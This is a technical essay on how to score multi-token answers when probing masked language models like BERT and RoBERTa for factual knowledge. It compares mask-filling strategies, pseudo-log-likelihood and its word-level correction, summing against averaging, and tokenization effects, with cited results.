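Looking up candidate words for RoBERTa without their leading space can cause two problems. The word "guitar" has no single token without its space, so a tester may drop a usable candidate. The word "France" does have one, but RoBERTa learned it from places where no space comes first, such as after an opening bracket. Its probability after "the capital of" will usually be very low, and comparing it with other candidates reveals little about the model's knowledge of geography. A simple safeguard is to tokenize the whole sentence with each candidate in place and check that exactly one token differs from the masked version.

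### Filling several masks

Dropping every split name leaves an odd sample of facts, so many testers put several masks in the blank instead. The simplest method predicts all of them at once. Kassner and colleagues use it in typed querying, with the score

$$\text{score}(e) = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} \log p(m_i = e_i \mid t_l)$$

Here e is a name with the tokens e₁ to e_l, t_l is the template with l masks, and m_i is the i-th mask. "Hamburg" gets its score from a sentence with one mask and "Hambourg" from a sentence with two.

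This method's weakness is that the model predicts each piece without using the others as context. For example, a model evenly split between New York and Los Angeles gives "New" and "Los" 50% each at the first mask, and "York" and "Angeles" 50% each at the second. "New Angeles" then scores the same as "New York". A candidate list removes "New Angeles", but "New York" still scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 rather than the 0.5 implied by the even split.

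Filling the masks in turn avoids this. The tester scores the first piece, writes it into the sentence, and then scores the next:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{l} \log p(m_i = e_i \mid t_l,\, e_1, \dots, e_{i-1})$$

With "New" in place, "York" becomes certain, and the product is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) compared such methods in *X-FACTR*, a test of facts in 23 languages. They used open queries, so multilingual BERT had to produce each answer itself. They tried filling the masks from left to right, and also filling the mask whose prediction was most confident first. Their strongest method for split answers in English also used *beam search*, which keeps several partly filled answers and continues with each. The table shows accuracy in percent.

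| How the masks are filled | English, one-token answers | English, split answers | English, all | Chinese, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 22.4 | 5.6 | 13.6 | 2.5 |
| Left to right | 20.4 | 6.6 | 13.5 | 5.1 |
| Most confident first | 19.5 | 7.4 | 13.6 | 6.6 |
| With beam search | 9.3 | 11.1 | 10.8 | 6.3 |

Better methods doubled the score on English answers that the tokenizer splits but lowered it on one-token answers, because the answer's length isn't specified. The program tries one to five masks and keeps the answer with the highest score. For "Enrique Iglesias used to communicate in", a single mask gives "Spanish", but the best multi-token method returns "his own words". When Jiang and colleagues supplied the right number of masks, accuracy rose by a relative 75% on average across languages, from a low base. In Chinese, where the tokenizer splits most answers, filling the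 masks one by one helped overall.

In a forced choice, the tester doesn't have to guess how many masks to use, because the number of tokens in each candidate is known. But candidates with different numbers of tokens are still scored in different sentences, and the number of masks gives the model a hint about the missing word. "Hamburg" is scored against all the other one-token fillers, while "Hambourg" is scored against all the two-token ones.

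Split answers also distort comparisons between languages. In *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) gave multilingual BERT the right number of masks for each answer, and it got 16.9% of the facts right in Italian and 1.3% in Japanese. On one-token answers, it scored about 15.3% in both languages, though Italian had 1,675 such answers and Japanese only 126. Across languages, accuracy correlated at −0.81 with the number of tokens in the answers and at most 0.51 with the amount of Wikipedia text.

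A score of 1.3% is a poor estimate of what multilingual BERT has learned in Japanese, but the evidence doesn't show that the model has learned as much in Japanese as in Italian and that the masks hide it. The 126 Japanese answers are probably common names that would be easy in any language. Splitting also doesn't always lower the score, since Italian's overall score is slightly higher than its score on one-token answers.

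Some of the errors are also harmless, because the prediction still contains the answer. Zhao and colleagues found that when a sentence has more masks than the answer needs, the model may fill the extra ones with "the" or an adjective, as in "a popular airport" for "a airport". Accepting any prediction that contained the right tokens raised the scores noticeably.

### Pseudo-log-likelihood

BEAR instead writes each candidate into the sentence and scores the result. For masked models, this takes a *pseudo-log-likelihood*, which Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2020) define in *Masked Language Model Scoring* as

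$$\text{PLL}(W) = \sum_{t=1}^{|W|} \log p(w_t \mid W_{\setminus t})$$

W is the sentence, w_t is its t-th token, and W_\t is the sentence with that token masked. A ten-token sentence takes ten runs of the model, each with a different token masked.

Salazar and colleagues illustrate the difference from an ordinary sentence probability with the phrase "San Francisco".

| Model | "San" | "Francisco" | Sum |
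|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (345 million parameters) | −7.749 | −0.944 | −8.693 |
| RoBERTa-large | −0.006 | −1.000 | −1.006 |

GPT-2 and RoBERTa give "Francisco" roughly the same probability after "San". But GPT-2 has to predict "San" with no text before it, while RoBERTa predicts "San" with "Francisco" already visible, so RoBERTa gives "San" a probability close to 1.

Salazar and colleagues see this as an advantage. They wanted to choose the best of 100 candidate transcripts from a speech recogniser, and ordinary probabilities give rare names low scores even when the speaker used them. The pseudo-log-likelihood instead gives higher scores to words that fit together. Rescoring with RoBERTa-large cut the share of wrong words on clean recordings from 7.26% to 5.05%, compared with 5.30% for GPT-2. In a test of facts, however, the same property lets a name score well because its parts predict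 each other.

### "Souvenir" against "gift"

The problem is worst when a single word is split into several tokens. BERT, for example, splits "souvenir" into "so", "##uven" and "##ir". Kauf and Ivanova (2023) show in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* that the original score greatly overestimates such words. Even if "souvenir" is surprising in a sentence, the model can easily guess "so" from the "##uven" and "##ir" that follow it.

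Their correction masks the rest of the word as well. When the program scores a token, it also hides every later token of the same word:

$$\text{PLL}_{\text{l2r}}(W) = \sum_{w}\sum_{t=1}^{|w|} \log p(w_t \mid W_{\setminus w_{\geq t}})$$

The outer sum runs over the words w, and the inner sum runs over each word's tokens from left to right. A stricter version, also tested, hides the whole word at every step, including the tokens already scored.

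The next table applies all three to "The traveler lost the souvenir" and "The traveler lost the gift". The probabilities are invented, and the log-probabilities are calculated from them.

| Token | Original score | Rest of the word masked | Whole word masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.90 (−0.11) | 0.001 (−6.91) | 0.001 (−6.91) |
| ##uven | 0.95 (−0.05) | 0.50 (−0.69) | 0.002 (−6.21) |
| ##ir | 0.99 (−0.01) | 0.99 (−0.01) | 0.005 (−5.30) |
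| **"souvenir", sum** | −0.17 | −7.61 | −18.42 |
| **"gift"** | 0.01 (−4.61) | 0.01 (−4.61) | 0.01 (−4.61) |

The original score makes "souvenir" about 85 times as probable as "gift". With the rest of the word masked, "gift" is about 20 times as probable as "souvenir", which is reasonable because "gift" is more common. Masking the whole word makes "gift" a million times as probable, because the program lowers the score of "souvenir" for both "##uven" and "##ir" as if each were hard to predict, although "so" nearly determines them.

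Kauf and Ivanova first checked the scores on short sentences about plausible and implausible events, in which BERT splits about a fifth of the words into multiple tokens. Longer sentences should tend to be less probable, but with the original score, sentences with more tokens tended to score higher. The original scores also barely correlated with GPT-2's. The correction fixed both problems. These effects were weaker in ordinary text, where BERT splits fewer words.

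The next test used BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has one grammatical sentence and one ungrammatical sentence, which usually differ by only one word. A model passes if it scores the grammatical sentence higher. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model got right.

| Model | Original score | Rest of the word masked | Whole word masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.2 | 84.7 | 83.1 |
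| BERT-large | 84.8 | 85.0 | 82.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 85.4 | 86.7 | 85.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 86.5 | 87.5 | 85.9 |

The correction improves every model's score, but by no more than 1.3 points. This small gain seems reasonable for sentences that share nearly all their words, since the inflation matters only where the tokenizer splits the two versions differently. It can distort results more when the comparison is between place names of very different lengths.

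BEAR uses the corrected score, but this score did only slightly better than the original when Wiland and colleagues added up the token scores, and the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.52). They had seen a larger benefit in early experiments on LAMA. The study included only six masked models, so a modest effect would be hard to detect.

Another reason may be that the correction stops at the end of a word, while many names on BEAR's lists have several words. When the program scores "Buenos", it leaves "Aires" visible, so "Buenos Aires" keeps the advantage that "San Francisco" had. Masking the rest of the name, rather than only the rest of the word, would treat "Buenos Aires" like "Kampala".

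### Both scores in use

*BabyLM*, a competition for models that learn from small amounts of text, still uses the original score, which masks one token at a time, according to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026). That paper's own masked model avoids the issue by adding up a word's probability over different ways of splitting it. *CardioLM* (2026), which trains models on medical text about the heart, reports both scores and notes that specialist words are more likely to break into pieces.

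The choice of score matters for bias tests too, because a tokenizer may keep one group's name whole and split another's. The original score can then favour the sentence with the split name, which can look like prejudice. *AmchiBias* (2026), a test of stereotypes about communities in Goa, uses Kauf and Ivanova's score for this reason, and checks whether the models' bias scores correlate with how many pieces the tokenizer splits the community names into.

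*Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) warns that masking one token at a time could underestimate the scores of words split into several tokens, whereas Kauf and Ivanova's measurements clearly point to overestimation. Its remedy is still similar to theirs. It masks either one or six tokens, starting at the target, and keeps whichever number works better on each task. Unlike Kauf and Ivanova's method, six masks will usually hide the following words as well, and choosing the better setting for each task inflates the results.

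### Adding up or averaging

Typed querying averages the log-probabilities of a name's tokens, while BEAR adds them up. A sum tends to favour short names, because each extra token can only lower it. Averaging introduces a different bias, although it seems an obvious way to correct for length.

In the invented example, the corrected sum for "souvenir" is −7.61, well below the −4.61 for "gift". Averaging over its three tokens gives −7.61 / 3 = −2.54, which ranks "souvenir" above "gift". Once "so" and "##uven" are in place, "##ir" is almost certain, so it raises the average without providing any information about the traveler. Wiland and colleagues use the same pair of words to explain why averaging gave worse results on BEAR. The correction made a large and significant difference when they averaged (p = 0.025), but not when they summed. This is consistent with the original score and averaging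 both favouring split words.

Jiang and colleagues tried dividing each answer's summed score by its number of masks because they feared that sums would favour short answers. Multilingual BERT's accuracy in English fell from 13.7% to 8.6%. It fell from 19.4% to 9.4% on one-token answers, and also fell on answers split into several tokens, from 7.5% to 6.2%.

Sindlinger and colleagues compared summed and averaged token scores on grammar tests, using causal models. One test checks whether a model prefers "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself". Their largest model got 75.0% of such pairs right with sums and 62.1% with averages. Their tokeniser splits "himself" into two tokens but keeps the other reflexive pronouns whole, so neither figure measures grammar alone. In another test, the correct sentence has an extra "not", as in "I'm not playing anymore". Averaging favours the longer sentence,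 which let a model pass even though its training text left out the sentences that could have taught it the rule. They conclude that averaging replaces a length bias with a bias that depends on how the tokeniser splits words.

Typed querying averages the scores of a name's pieces because Kassner and colleagues predict all the masks at once, which gives each piece a low probability, much as in the last column of the "souvenir" table. A sum would put "souvenir" far behind, at −18.42 against −4.61, whereas the average of −6.14 is much closer. Averaging makes more sense with this method than with BEAR's, where later pieces of a word are already easy to predict.

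To compare how well models predict a text, Salazar and colleagues suggest dividing each model's total score by the number of words instead of tokens, because BERT and RoBERTa split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

### Scoring the answer or the whole sentence

BEAR adds up the scores of every token in the sentence, including those in "The capital of Uganda is", which are the same tokens for every candidate answer. Wiland and colleagues found that accuracy dropped significantly when they scored only the answer, although this takes much less computation. With the full method, BERT-base was about four times as slow as a GPT-2 of similar size. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* compared sums and averages over the answer and over the whole sentence, and the whole-sentence sum gave the best balance of accuracy and calibration for both masked and causal models.

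This is a little surprising. Wiland and colleagues justify scoring the whole sentence with the identity

$$\log p(a \mid t) = \log p(a, t) - \log p(t)$$

where a is the answer and t is the template with the subject filled in. The last term is the same for every candidate, so ranking whole sentences should give the same order as ranking answers. That holds for true sentence probabilities. If the answer comes last, a causal model even gives identical scores to all the words before it, and only the full stop can make a difference. A masked model is another matter, because its whole-sentence score counts the fit between "Uganda" and "Kampala" twice.

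That double counting may make the model overconfident, but it could also help accuracy. For a sentence with just a subject x and an answer y, and with consistent predictions, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x \mid y) = 2\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y) + \log p(x)$$

The last term is the same for every candidate. The term −log p(y) penalises answers that are probable whatever the subject, so this is a milder form of Holtzman and colleagues' correction.

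In the invented example of Owen Hughes's native language, "English" had a probability of 0.30 and "Welsh" 0.06 with the name shown. With the name hidden, the probabilities were 0.40 and 0.002. Scoring only the answer picks "English". The whole-sentence score, leaving out log p(x), is 2 × (−1.20) + 0.92 = −1.49 for "English" and 2 × (−2.81) + 6.21 = 0.59 for "Welsh", so it picks "Welsh".

In BEAR, every answer to a relation is correct equally often, so penalising popular answers should raise accuracy. The same penalty could lower accuracy on a test where popular answers are correct more often. Part of the advantage of whole-sentence scoring may therefore come from using a balanced test, and running both methods on LAMA's unbalanced facts would show how much.

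### What a string gains from being one token

A model may learn a word less well if the tokenizer splits it, and even a perfect way of combining tokens would not fix this. The effect is hard to measure because words in the vocabulary are mostly more common than words outside it, so comparing "hello" with "appoggiatura" would mainly measure frequency. A model also learns each word under only one way of splitting it, so we can't compare how well it learns the same word split and unsplit.

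Lesci and colleagues used the vocabulary cut-off to isolate the effect of tokenisation. A tokeniser adds entries to its vocabulary one at a time and stops at an arbitrary number, such as 32,000. The last few entries added are very similar to the first few left out, so a sudden drop in probability at the cut-off must come from the cut-off itself. They kept the tokeniser running past that point to find the strings that narrowly missed inclusion, trained models with the normal vocabulary, and compared strings within a window of 5,000 around the cut-off. Economists call this a *regression discontinuity design*.

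In a model with 57 million parameters (not counting its word vectors), strings just inside the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72, and the estimate for the same strings outside it was −10.60. Being a single token therefore raised a string's log-probability by 2.88, making it roughly 17 times as probable. With a WordPiece tokenizer the difference was 2.51. In a model with 850 million parameters it was about 1, or a factor of 2.7.

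A perfect model would show no difference, since the characters are the same either way. An untrained model shows a large one. If every token has a probability of 1 in 32,000, a string of two tokens has a probability of 1 in 32,000 squared, so its log-probability is 10.4 lower than that of a single token. The gap fell sharply early in training, then slowly grew again in the small model and showed no sign of disappearing in the larger ones. The probabilities of strings in the vocabulary also varied less between contexts.

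All of these were causal models in the style of Llama, trained on English text, so the numbers don't transfer directly to BERT. A masked model would very likely show a gap too, but it might be smaller, because the text after a word helps to identify it, or larger, because the model is trained on fewer predictions per sentence.

A gap of 1 would be enough to matter, since "Kampala" beat "Bandar Seri Begawan" by only 0.9 in Wiland and colleagues' illustration. This bias is also the opposite of the one Kauf and Ivanova corrected. The original pseudo-log-likelihood favours split words, and once a tester removes that advantage, they may score lower than unsplit words because the model learns them less well. Comparing candidates with the same number of tokens is safest, but this excludes many of the names that multi-token scoring lets a tester include.
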